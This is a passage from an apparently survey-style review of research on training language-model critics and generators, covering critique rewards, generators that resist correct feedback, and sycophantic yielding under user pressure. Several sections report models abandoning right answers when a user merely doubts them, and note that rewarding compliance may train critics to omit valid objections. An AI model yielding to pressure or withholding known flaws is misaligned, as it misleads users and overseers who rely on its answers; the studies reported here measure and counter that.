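If a task has a known answer, the critic's reward can depend on whether the revision is correct. In tests on GSM8K, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this reward alone made the critic too cautious. It learned to protect right answers but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed. They also tried a reward of 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic got more wrong answers fixed, but it did not effectively reduce the number of right answers that became wrong after revision.

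Xi and colleagues traced both problems to the critic's judgement of the draft. Each reward made the critic better at recognizing either correct drafts or incorrect ones, and worse at recognizing the other kind. They therefore split training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly stating whether the draft is right. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revision is correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks. *RefCritic* (2025), which covers mathematics, also combines a reward for judgement with one for the revision.

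*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage idea to web pages, where a browser can run functional tests on every revision. A single model, Qwen3.5-9B, drafted, criticized and revised the pages. As the critic, it received the requirements and the page's code but not the test results. Its reward for diagnosis measured how accurately it identified which requirements the page met, and its reward for helpfulness was the average rise in test score over three revisions.

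When the critic was trained first on the diagnosis reward and later on both diagnosis and helpfulness, the revised pages scored 41.5 on the WebRise benchmark and 38.9 on WebGen-Bench. Training with both rewards from the start gave 39.5 and 33.2, and training with helpfulness alone gave 38.0 and 34.6. A version that learned to revise without critique scored 40.0 and 26.7, so on WebRise, training a critic only for helpfulness gave worse results than using no critic. Meng and colleagues argue that helpfulness is an unreliable signal early in training because it depends on the reviser's current skill as well as the critique.

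### Larger critics and larger generators

A story or a research report has no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether a revision is better. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for such tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They first tested whether a critique's usefulness depends on the generator that receives it, using 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments, and changing one model at a time.

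Kim and colleagues measured three things on a 10-point scale. A judge model rated the quality of the critique without access to the revision. It separately rated compliance, which they call adherence, or how fully the revision followed the critique. The benchmark's evaluator measured the gain from draft to revision. The table shows what changed when a larger critic replaced a smaller one while the draft and the generator stayed the same.

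| Generator | Critic's size | Critique quality | Compliance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

The judge always rated the larger critic's critiques higher, but compliance fell for two generators and barely changed for the other three. The gain was positive in every case but never exceeded 0.15 points. When Kim and colleagues instead kept the draft and critique fixed and gave them to a larger generator, compliance rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the gain rose by 0.31 to 0.56.

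Some of that extra gain probably doesn't come from the critique, because a stronger model can improve a weaker model's draft without one. The rise in compliance is better evidence that larger generators make more use of the same critique.

One of their examples shows how a better critique can be harder to use. The task was to write a birthday love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The 8B critic recommended small changes, such as tightening wordy lines and echoing earlier imagery at the end, and the Qwen3-8B generator made them. The 32B critic recommended a redesign with varied line lengths, 12 to 14 lines, a seasonal emotional arc and a quiet ending. The generator used several of the suggested images but produced 17 lines, more than the task allowed. The judge rated the 32B critique higher than the 8B one (8.67 against 7.83), but compliance was lower (3.00 against 8.25). Kim and colleagues call this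 a reachability gap. They chose such examples to illustrate the gap, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### Training a critic for one generator

Their reward, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore), is meant to train a critic for a particular generator. A judge, the open model gpt-oss-120B, receives the task, draft, critique and revision. It scores whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the generator complied, whether the criticized aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only that score is used as the reward.

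For each draft, the critic writes four critiques and the generator revises the draft once under each. Training compares the four scores with one another:

weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If the scores are 8, 6, 6 and 4, the weights are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the first and less likely to write ones like the last. All four share a draft and a generator, so an easy task or a capable generator cannot by itself give a critique a high weight.

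Kim and colleagues gave the same Qwen3-8B generator different kinds of feedback on the same drafts to separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench.

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | +1.49 |
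| Critic rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| TAIScore critic | +2.78 |

The generator gained almost a point with no feedback, about a third of what it gained with the TAIScore critic, a trained 8B model. The untrained 120B critic added only half a point to the no-feedback gain, while the TAIScore critic added 1.8. A reward based on the revision alone, similar to RCO's, accounts for much of the trained critic's advantage. Having the judge also assess the critique and compliance added another 0.67 points.

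The revisions can also train the generator. A judge that does not receive the critique selects revisions that improve on their drafts, and training on these makes the generator more likely to write the revision as its first draft. As the generator improves, its weaknesses change, and critiques that once helped may become redundant. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds.

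After three rounds of alternating critic and generator training, the generator scored 76.72 on WritingBench without receiving any critique. It scored 75.96 when the critic and generator each trained only once on the same total amount of data, and 75.41 when the critiques came from the untrained 120B critic. These differences are small, but when three human annotators compared the alternating and single-stage versions on 50 prompts, a majority preferred the alternating version on 36 and the single-stage version on 5.

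The critic's advantage depends on which generator it was trained to help. Kim and colleagues trained two other critics, one to help Llama-3.2-3B and one to help Qwen3-4B, then used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 2.29 points with the first and 2.75 with the second, compared with 3.63 with the critic trained for it. Both did worse than the untrained 120B critic, which had produced a gain of 3.08. A developer who replaces the generator may therefore lose the benefit of having trained a small critic.

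The method also relies on the judge to recognize real weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie. This agreement makes the reward less likely to reflect one model's quirks, though two models can make the same mistakes in judging writing.

Rewarding compliance may also train the critic to leave out valid objections that its generator cannot yet act on. Leaving them out is reasonable if the only aim is a better revision, but a critic that reports flaws to a person should still include them.

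### Filtering critiques from a weaker model

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied critics weaker than the generator. They hope that people or weaker models can guide a system without being able to check its work fully. A weak critic might not know the answer but could still point out a missing condition or a boundary case. Unlike RCO and TAIScore, their method uses revisions to select critiques and trains only the generator.

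The first experiment tested weak critics without training the generator. Phi-4-14B's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 50.5% to 52.0% after it revised its answers in response to a 3.8B critic. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, its score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Qwen3-8B with a 1.7B critic improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition maths problems, a difference of two problems. The experiment did not test revision without a critique, so part of each gain may come from having a second attempt.

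Another test suggests how large that part might be. For each problem, Jin and colleagues looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it on all the drafts. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded:

| | No critique or revision | Ordinary weak critiques | Worst critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

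The bad critiques eliminated the gain on GPQA but left most of it on IFEval. The IFEval result would be expected if revising helped almost regardless of the critique. But some problems may have had no harmful critique to choose, which would make the worst condition less severe than it sounds.

To make such gains permanent, Jin and colleagues developed on-policy critique distillation. "On-policy" means that the critiques always concern the current model's own answers. The method repeats these steps:

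1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model critiques each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer in response to its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a rubric finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance.
5. The strong model learns from the critiques that pass, then writes new answers for the next round.

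In the learning step, the same model acts as teacher, with the critique in its prompt, and as student, without it. At each token of the original answer, both assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If a critique is about units, for example, the teacher may give a higher probability to a conversion at the point where the original answer skipped it, and the student learns to do the same without seeing the critique. The student never trains on the revised answer, which is used only to test the critique.

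A revision can be correct even if the critique was not useful. If the original answer was already right, a remark such as "check your reasoning" passes the correctness check as long as the generator keeps its answer. The generator may also find its own mistake on a second attempt, or guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. The rubric is meant to catch vague or irrelevant critiques that pass in these ways. The rubric alone would not be enough, because a relevant and plausible critique can still lead to a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues tested the two checks only in combination, so the contribution of each is unknown.

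To check correctness, whoever runs the filter needs a known answer or some other reliable test for every training question, though the weak critic does not. This limits the method in the situation that motivated it, where nobody can reliably check the strong model's work. Where answers are available, a developer could also train the strong model on them directly, but the main experiments do not test this.

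Training improved the strong models, but unevenly. On IFEval, average accuracy without critiques rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, with a dip to 64.8% along the way. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Jin and colleagues highlight the peaks, but choosing the best round by its test score overstates the improvement a developer could expect, especially with only 121 questions.

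### Damaging good critiques on purpose

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) required human critiques to lead to successful revisions. A model drafts a detailed description of a video, and a trained annotator critiques it. The model revises the description using the critique, and the annotator keeps correcting the critique until the description is accurate. A second person then reviews the result. Cen and colleagues used the drafts, critiques and final descriptions to train Qwen3-VL-8B to describe videos, judge descriptions and write critiques.

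To find out which qualities of a critique mattered, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the human critiques in one of three ways before training. Suppose the original critique said that a man was wearing black, not white:

- An inaccurate version said that he was wearing blue, not white. If the draft had no errors, Gemini invented one.
- An incomplete version left out a necessary correction.
- A non-constructive version said only that he was not wearing white.

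The first and third scores below measure word overlap with reference texts. The second is the percentage of cases in which the model rated the corrected description above the draft; guessing would give 50%. The loss from each kind of damage is in brackets.

| Critiques used in training | Describing videos | Judging descriptions | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
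| Non-constructive | 13.4 (−4.8) | 67.2 (−22.6) | 32.9 (−8.8) |
| Incomplete | 12.5 (−5.7) | 56.6 (−33.2) | 28.7 (−13.0) |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 (−6.1) | 47.1 (−42.7) | 21.9 (−19.8) |

Inaccuracy did the most harm on all three tasks. A model trained only on the final descriptions, with no critiques or judgements, scored 12.0 for describing videos, so the extra training data brought almost no benefit on that task when the critiques were inaccurate. Each of the three flaws matters, but their ranking is less certain because one invented error and one missing correction don't do equal damage. Some of the loss in critique writing was also to be expected, since the reference critiques were accurate, complete and constructive.

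Critiques that had not been deliberately damaged also varied enough in quality to affect the scores. Human critiques from before the second person's review gave scores of 14.8, 73.1 and 35.7. Critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with access to the video gave 12.7, 62.0 and 26.2, which were lower on every task than the scores from human critiques with the fixes removed.

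## Generators that do not take up correct feedback

A valid objection improves an answer only if the generator uses it. In Kim and colleagues' birthday poem example, a critique satisfied a judge but went largely unused. Their critics also made mistakes, however, so the generator was not always at fault. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of the critic's mistakes by letting it see the correct answer. The generators still had not corrected some of their errors after ten rounds, a shortfall they call "feedback friction".

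### A critic that knows the answer

The generator first answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the critic receives the question, all earlier attempts, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. It explains what went wrong without revealing the final answer, and a program masks the answer if the critic states it anyway. The generator then tries again with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in its prompt. The loop ends when the answer is right or after ten rounds.

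Right answers never receive feedback, so the loop cannot make them wrong and accuracy cannot fall. In the formula given earlier for the change in accuracy, the false alarm rate f is therefore zero, and r, the share of wrong drafts that receive a valid objection, is close to 1. That leaves p · c, the chance that the generator accepts the objection multiplied by the chance that its revision then works. The experiment measures this product but does not measure p and c separately.

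The generators were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. GPT-4.1 mini was the critic. The nine tasks covered competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA) and two kinds of five-digit multiplication, one of them in base 16.

### How much the feedback helped

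Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started at around 50% and the other models at 20% to 35%. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. Flawed feedback lowers this ceiling. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below it on AIME, or roughly five to seven of the 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

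The explanations did help the Llama models, which Jiang and colleagues also tested with feedback that stated only that the answer was wrong. With explanations, Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than without them, and at 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points higher. Many of the corrected answers were to questions the model rarely got right alone. On 122 of the trivia questions, Llama 3.3 alone was correct in at most 10 of 100 attempts per question. Feedback raised its accuracy on those questions from 4.1% to 75.4%, although hints from a critic that has the correct answer may nearly reveal it.

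On GPQA without explanations, Maverick reached only about 86%, even though it had ten rounds and a record of its earlier answers. Each question has four options, so a generator that ruled out every option it had already tried would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because a model can choose an untried option without knowing anything about the subject.

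### What went wrong in the remaining failures

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that persisted. It read the exchanges with the two Claude versions and decided whether the generator had failed to use the feedback, the feedback was at fault, or something else had gone wrong. The table gives the share of errors in each category.

| Task | Claude 3.7 version | Feedback resisted | Feedback at fault | Other |
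|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Standard | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Standard | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

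Resistance was the largest category everywhere, but some of the percentages probably describe very few errors. The GPQA figures for extended thinking are six sevenths and one seventh, so they could come from only seven questions. Bad feedback was more common on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the critic had the correct answer but no worked solution. In one such case, about a homeowner whose house burned down after she missed two insurance premiums, the critic repeatedly wrote that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the premiums. The correct answer required the opposite, so o4-mini attributed the error to the feedback.

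Two human annotators checked samples of o4-mini's labels, and agreement was 96%. This supports the sorting, but "resistance" covers any failure to use the feedback properly, whether the generator rejected the advice or tried to follow it and failed.

Resistance to feedback can even include reasonable disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. The critic replied that the revolution had started with a different cereal, but it gave no evidence and could not name the crop. Scout chose wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so Scout had a good reason to keep its answer, even though it was wrong according to the answer key.

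### Possible causes

Jiang and colleagues conclude that confidence predicts resistance. They measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is low when a model keeps giving the same answer and high when its answers vary. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by final answer, and computed

H = −Σ P(group) · log P(group)

The entropy H is 0 if all the samples agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Improvement is the share of initial errors that the model went on to correct. It was close to zero where entropy was low and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 where entropy was high.

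Low entropy across the 50 samples may explain less of the resistance than it seems to, because the prompts for those samples already contained the earlier answer and the feedback. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback, the low entropy is partly a measurement of the resistance it is supposed to predict. Jiang and colleagues also measured confidence before any feedback, using the probability the model gave to its first answer. That measure predicted whether the first answer was right, but it had no consistent relation to later improvement.

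Other explanations found little support:

- Familiarity with the subject did not seem to matter. On PopQA, accuracy showed no consistent pattern with how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages.
- Longer calculations did not make feedback less effective. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, though it started lower (0.9% against 2.2%).
- The models mostly failed on different questions. At least one of the three Llama models failed on 141 of the five-digit multiplications, but all three failed on only one of them. The overlap was largest on AIME, at 5 of 14.

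Jiang and colleagues also asked the models directly. More than 95% of the replies expressed understanding of the feedback and more than 96% expressed willingness to update, but the models went on to repeat their mistakes. These replies are weak evidence of agreement, because a model that agrees with any feedback would give the same ones. Only a comparison with replies to wrong feedback could reveal whether a model does this.

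### Forcing the generator to try something else

Scout and Maverick tended to repeat themselves, so Jiang and colleagues tried to make them vary their answers. They first raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, which makes sampling more random. The answers became more varied, but accuracy barely improved because there were too many possible wrong answers to explore.

They then combined the higher temperature with a rule against repetition. The model wrote 25 answers, and the program discarded those whose final answer had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. This helped more, on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, the rule eliminates wrong options that the models had failed to eliminate themselves, so part of the gain requires no understanding of the feedback. The rule also depends on knowing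 that every earlier answer was wrong, and an ordinary generator-critic system lacks this information.

Jiang and colleagues suggest training generators to use feedback better, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

### Evidence from 2026

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the *Feedback Friction* experiment on 2026 models. The closest newer measurement, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback on a flawed response. On naturally occurring cases, a large model resolved the issue 70% of the time without the feedback and 89% with it. A small model improved from 26% to 53%, so it still failed in nearly half of the cases with feedback. These rates are not directly comparable with those in *Feedback Friction*, because the critic there had to hide the answer, while a user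 can state what they want.

Two other experiments suggest that a failed attempt in the prompt may encourage the model to copy it, a cause that Jiang and colleagues did not test. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that use software tools and often repeat a call that has just failed. When the prompt showed a different failed call instead, the log-probability of the original call was 13.7 lower, making it several hundred thousand times less likely. Most of the tendency to repeat a call therefore came from having that particular call in the prompt.

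*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found a similar problem in small code models. The models solved fewer problems when they were shown their failed program and asked for another than when they were sampled again without it. Adding facts from a checker about the failure made up the loss but overall brought no gain over sampling again. Since the generators in *Feedback Friction* saw all their earlier wrong answers, copying may have contributed there too. But those models were much larger, and measuring the effect of copying would require running the experiment without the failed answers in the prompt.

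### Disagreement, inability and neglect

A generator may fail to act on a valid objection because it disagrees, because it agrees but cannot carry out the fix, or because it ignores the point. Suppose a critic correctly objects that `last_n` returns the whole list when n is 0. A generator that disagrees might keep the code and argue that the whole list is the right result. One that agrees but cannot fix it might change the slice to `items[-max(n, 1):]`, which returns one item instead of an empty list. One that ignores the objection might tidy the variable names without mentioning the n = 0 case. The test for n = 0 fails in all three cases, so they cannot be distinguished by checking only whether the answer is correct.

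These cases also need different responses. If the generator disagrees with the critique, evidence such as a failing test may settle the matter. If it agrees but fails to fix the error, the critique needs to describe the repair in more detail, or a more capable model has to take over. If it ignored the critique, the system can require a reply to each objection.

Only some of the results from Jiang and colleagues show which reason applies. Scout's answer about wheat looks like disagreement, but on a geometry problem Scout seems to have agreed and failed to carry out the fix. The problem asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the region near the centre was a rectangle with sides half as long. The critic explained that the region's boundary consists of perpendicular bisectors, the lines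 of points equally far from the centre and a corner. Scout said it had changed its approach and mentioned the bisectors in its next attempt, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again. The correct answer is 1/2, because each bisector cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half.

The base-16 multiplication task also suggests that generators were unable to use the feedback. The feedback included all the intermediate products and omitted only the final sum, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. However, some of the critic's comments on base-16 arithmetic were wrong, so the generators were not responsible for every failure.

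### Labelling the response to each objection

A more direct way to distinguish these reasons is to look at how the generator replies to each objection. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, did this for a system that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both proposer and critic. Claude Opus 4.6 then split the critiques into 332 separate demands and gave the reply to each one of four labels:

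| Label | What the reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim | 61% |
| Answered | Gives a reason or evidence, or states a ground for refusing the demand | 27% |
| Partial | Takes up the demand but leaves part of it unmet | 9% |
| Dropped | Does not take up the demand | 3% |

The labels separate neglect from disagreement. Neglect was rare in this system, where the proposer ignored only about ten of the 332 demands and gave a substantive answer to about 90. The labels are less useful for detecting inability. If the proposer admits an error but supplies no replacement, its reply counts as partial, but if it promises a correction, the reply may count as conceded even when the revised hypothesis is still wrong.

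The labels also do not show whether the proposer responded well. Byun and colleagues told the judge not to consider which side was scientifically right, and nobody knew the true biological mechanisms, so some of the concessions may have been unsupported. The paper reports no human check of these labels. Byun and colleagues did use three different models to repeat a separate judgement, whether two hypotheses describe the same mechanism, but that does not validate the labels for replies.

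That separate judgement does show that critique changed the hypotheses, so the proposer's concessions were more than polite wording. Byun and colleagues reran the system several times from the same opening hypotheses. Without critique, matched hypotheses from different runs always described the same mechanism. With one round of critique, 58% to 76% of them described different mechanisms, depending on the finding. Without the true mechanisms to compare against, the researchers could not tell which changes were improvements.

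When a test exists, a developer can combine the labels with the revision's test result. If `last_n` still fails the test for n = 0 and the reply concedes the objection, the generator agreed but could not carry out the fix. If the reply instead argues against the objection, the generator disagreed and was wrong.

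## Resisting weak criticism without losing the ability to update

Jiang and colleagues showed that generators often keep wrong answers after correct feedback. A generator can also give up a right answer because someone doubts it. Developers can train a model to resist this pressure, but it may then keep its wrong answers too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviours in the same models.

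### Yielding and updating

Unsupported yielding, introduced earlier, is giving up a right answer under pressure alone. Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. To measure them, Ma and colleagues first had a model answer a question alone. A simulated user then sent one of three messages, and the model answered again:

- Pressure: the user suggests a particular wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure.
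- Evidence: the user passes on a reference note that supports the correct answer.
- User's claim: the user gives the same note as their own opinion, beginning with "I think".

Write y* for the correct answer, ŷ₀ for the model's first answer, and ŷₚ and ŷₑ for its answers after pressure and after evidence. The two rates are

yielding rate = |{x : ŷ₀ = y* and ŷₚ ≠ y*}| / |{x : ŷ₀ = y*}|

updating rate = |{x : ŷ₀ ≠ y* and ŷₑ = y*}| / |{x : ŷ₀ ≠ y*}|

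If a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right and abandons 15 of those answers under pressure, its yielding rate is 25%. If the notes help it correct 10 of its 40 wrong answers, its updating rate is also 25%. In the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, the yielding rate corresponds to q · h and the updating rate to p · c.

The questions came from four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers lesser-known people and places, EX-FEVER contains claims to be judged true or false, and AQuA contains multiple-choice maths problems. The table gives each model's average over the four, before any extra training.

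| Model | Yielding | Updating on evidence | Updating on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Three of the four models abandoned nearly half or more of their right answers. Qwen3-8B abandoned far fewer, but it also updated the least. All four left many errors uncorrected, even though some notes stated the answer. For example, one question asked what Magdeburg is the capital of, and the note said it is the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. Updating was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 7% to 17%, where the model might have to infer the answer from the note. One question asked for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The note gave the areas of Nauru and Monaco and their ranks by size, and the model had to work out that the answer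 was Nauru.

Updating fell by 7 to 15 points when the user presented the note as their own claim. Most of the drop came from EX-FEVER, while updating rose slightly on TruthfulQA. A critic may therefore succeed more often by quoting a source than by stating the same facts as its opinion, at least when the generator has to judge whether a claim is true.

The test may not show how a generator would respond to a critic agent, because the pressure came from a simulated user. The user also named a wrong answer, and a model's reaction to that may not predict its reaction to plain doubt. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested newer commercial models on moral judgements and found almost no correlation between the two reactions. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.0 points more often when the user mildly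 questioned the verdict.

Ma and colleagues did not test misleading evidence either. Every note supported the correct answer, and they say that false, conflicting and unreliable evidence fall outside their setup. A model that accepted every note would therefore get a perfect updating score.

### Training a model to resist

Ma and colleagues then tried to improve the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. In one set of examples, the preferred response kept a right answer under pressure, and in another it corrected a wrong answer after evidence was presented. Joint training used both sets.

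After training only to resist pressure, Llama-3.1 yielded 32.9 points less often on EX-FEVER. But its updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points with reference notes and by 48.9 points when the user claimed the same facts. On AQuA, training only for updating raised both rates, by 15.0 points for updating on reference notes and by 11.7 points for yielding.

EX-FEVER may exaggerate the conflict between resisting pressure and updating. It has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it, and a model that changes its answers less often will yield less and update less regardless of how it evaluates the evidence. But the conflict also appeared on AQuA, which has five options per question, where training Llama-3.1 against pressure cut yielding by 25.9 points and the two updating rates by 18.3 and 53.2 points. On PopQA, where the model writes its own answer, the same training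 cut yielding by 41.9 points but raised both updating rates by about 10 points, so resisting pressure doesn't always reduce updating.

Training against pressure lowered yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates also fell, though in one case by only 1.2 points. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded more often on every dataset after the training.

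Joint training helped. On EX-FEVER, it kept most of the resistance, cutting Llama-3.1's yielding by 26.4 points, while updating rose by 0.9 and 9.7 points. But in seven of the 16 combinations, some measures improved while others got worse. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had reported that models trained only to resist lost the ability to accept correct persuasion, and that a balanced mixture gave the best overall accuracy. A developer who checks only whether a newly trained generator yields less would miss any loss in its ability to accept correct criticism.

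### Do the two behaviours share a mechanism?

Ma and colleagues looked inside the models for a reason why the two behaviours are hard to separate. They scored neurons and attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions in the text) by how much each one seemed to push the model between the right answer and a particular wrong one. If m is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, a component's score is the average of

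(activation with the message − activation without it) × ∂m/∂(activation)

Ma and colleagues calculated the scores once for pressure on right answers and once for evidence on wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the two sets of 50 highest-scoring neurons shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 would almost never share even one. To check that the components affected the model's behaviour, they copied the activations of the top 5,000 from a run with the message into a run without it. On PopQA, this reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect, while copying random components reproduced almost none.

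They also averaged the shifts that each kind of message caused in the model's overall internal state. The two average shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

This evidence fits a shared mechanism, but both comparisons use a conversation with no second message as the baseline, so some of the overlap may come simply from reading a reply. Cosine similarities can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and for correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the measurement after shuffling the labels gave similar values, from 0.6 to 0.9.

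If the directions do overlap, one remedy is to remove the overlap before using them. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs. In the orthogonalized version, Ma and colleagues first subtracted from each direction the part that pointed along the other:

v′(yielding) = v(yielding) − projection of v(yielding) onto v(updating)

Ma and colleagues did the same for the updating direction. On TruthfulQA, ten of 36 settings then improved both updating rates without increasing yielding, up from five. With Llama-3.1's best setting, yielding fell by 9.4 points and the two updating rates rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. The test had only 120 questions, so these changes amount to about five fewer abandoned answers, three more corrections on the first updating rate and one more on the second. Gemma's best setting used the original directions. Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

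Lee had less success. A steering direction that kept Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers also cut its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Steering only when the first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but using a classifier to predict which answers were right raised it by at most 0.4 points. As with Zhang's gate and the filters discussed earlier, the difficulty was knowing when to intervene.

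### Rewarding each change separately

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, built the distinction between good and bad revisions into the reward. Despite its name, ReCrit trains the generator. The model answers a science question, receives feedback and answers again, and its reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Xu and colleagues' name | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
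| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

Xi and colleagues tried rewarding a critic more for repaired answers than for preserved ones, but this did little to stop right answers from becoming wrong. ReCrit adds a direct penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Its feedback is chosen at random to oppose, support or neutrally question the first answer, and contains no information about the subject. Because the tone of the feedback doesn't reveal whether the answer is right, the model cannot do well by changing its answer whenever the feedback opposes it.

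These rewards favour caution. Ending up wrong instead of right costs 1.6 if the first answer was right (from +0.6 to −1.0) but 1.1 if it was wrong (from +1.0 to −0.1). Suppose the first answer is right with probability s, and changing a wrong answer fixes it with probability c. Changing the answer pays only if

1.1 · (1 − s) · c > 1.6 · s

Even if changing a wrong answer always fixed it (c = 1), the model should change its answer only when s, the probability that the original answer is right, is below about 41%. The threshold would be 50% if the reward were 1 for any right final answer and 0 for any wrong one.

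Accuracy after feedback, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. For the 9B model, Xu and colleagues also added the system's parts one at a time. The two middle columns below are percentages of all questions.

| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
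| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Separate rewards for the four changes | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| With adjusted reward weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| With a finalization model | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased good and bad changes about equally. With separate rewards and adjusted weights, the model corrected more errors than the untrained model and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Ma and colleagues' training often failed to achieve this selectivity.

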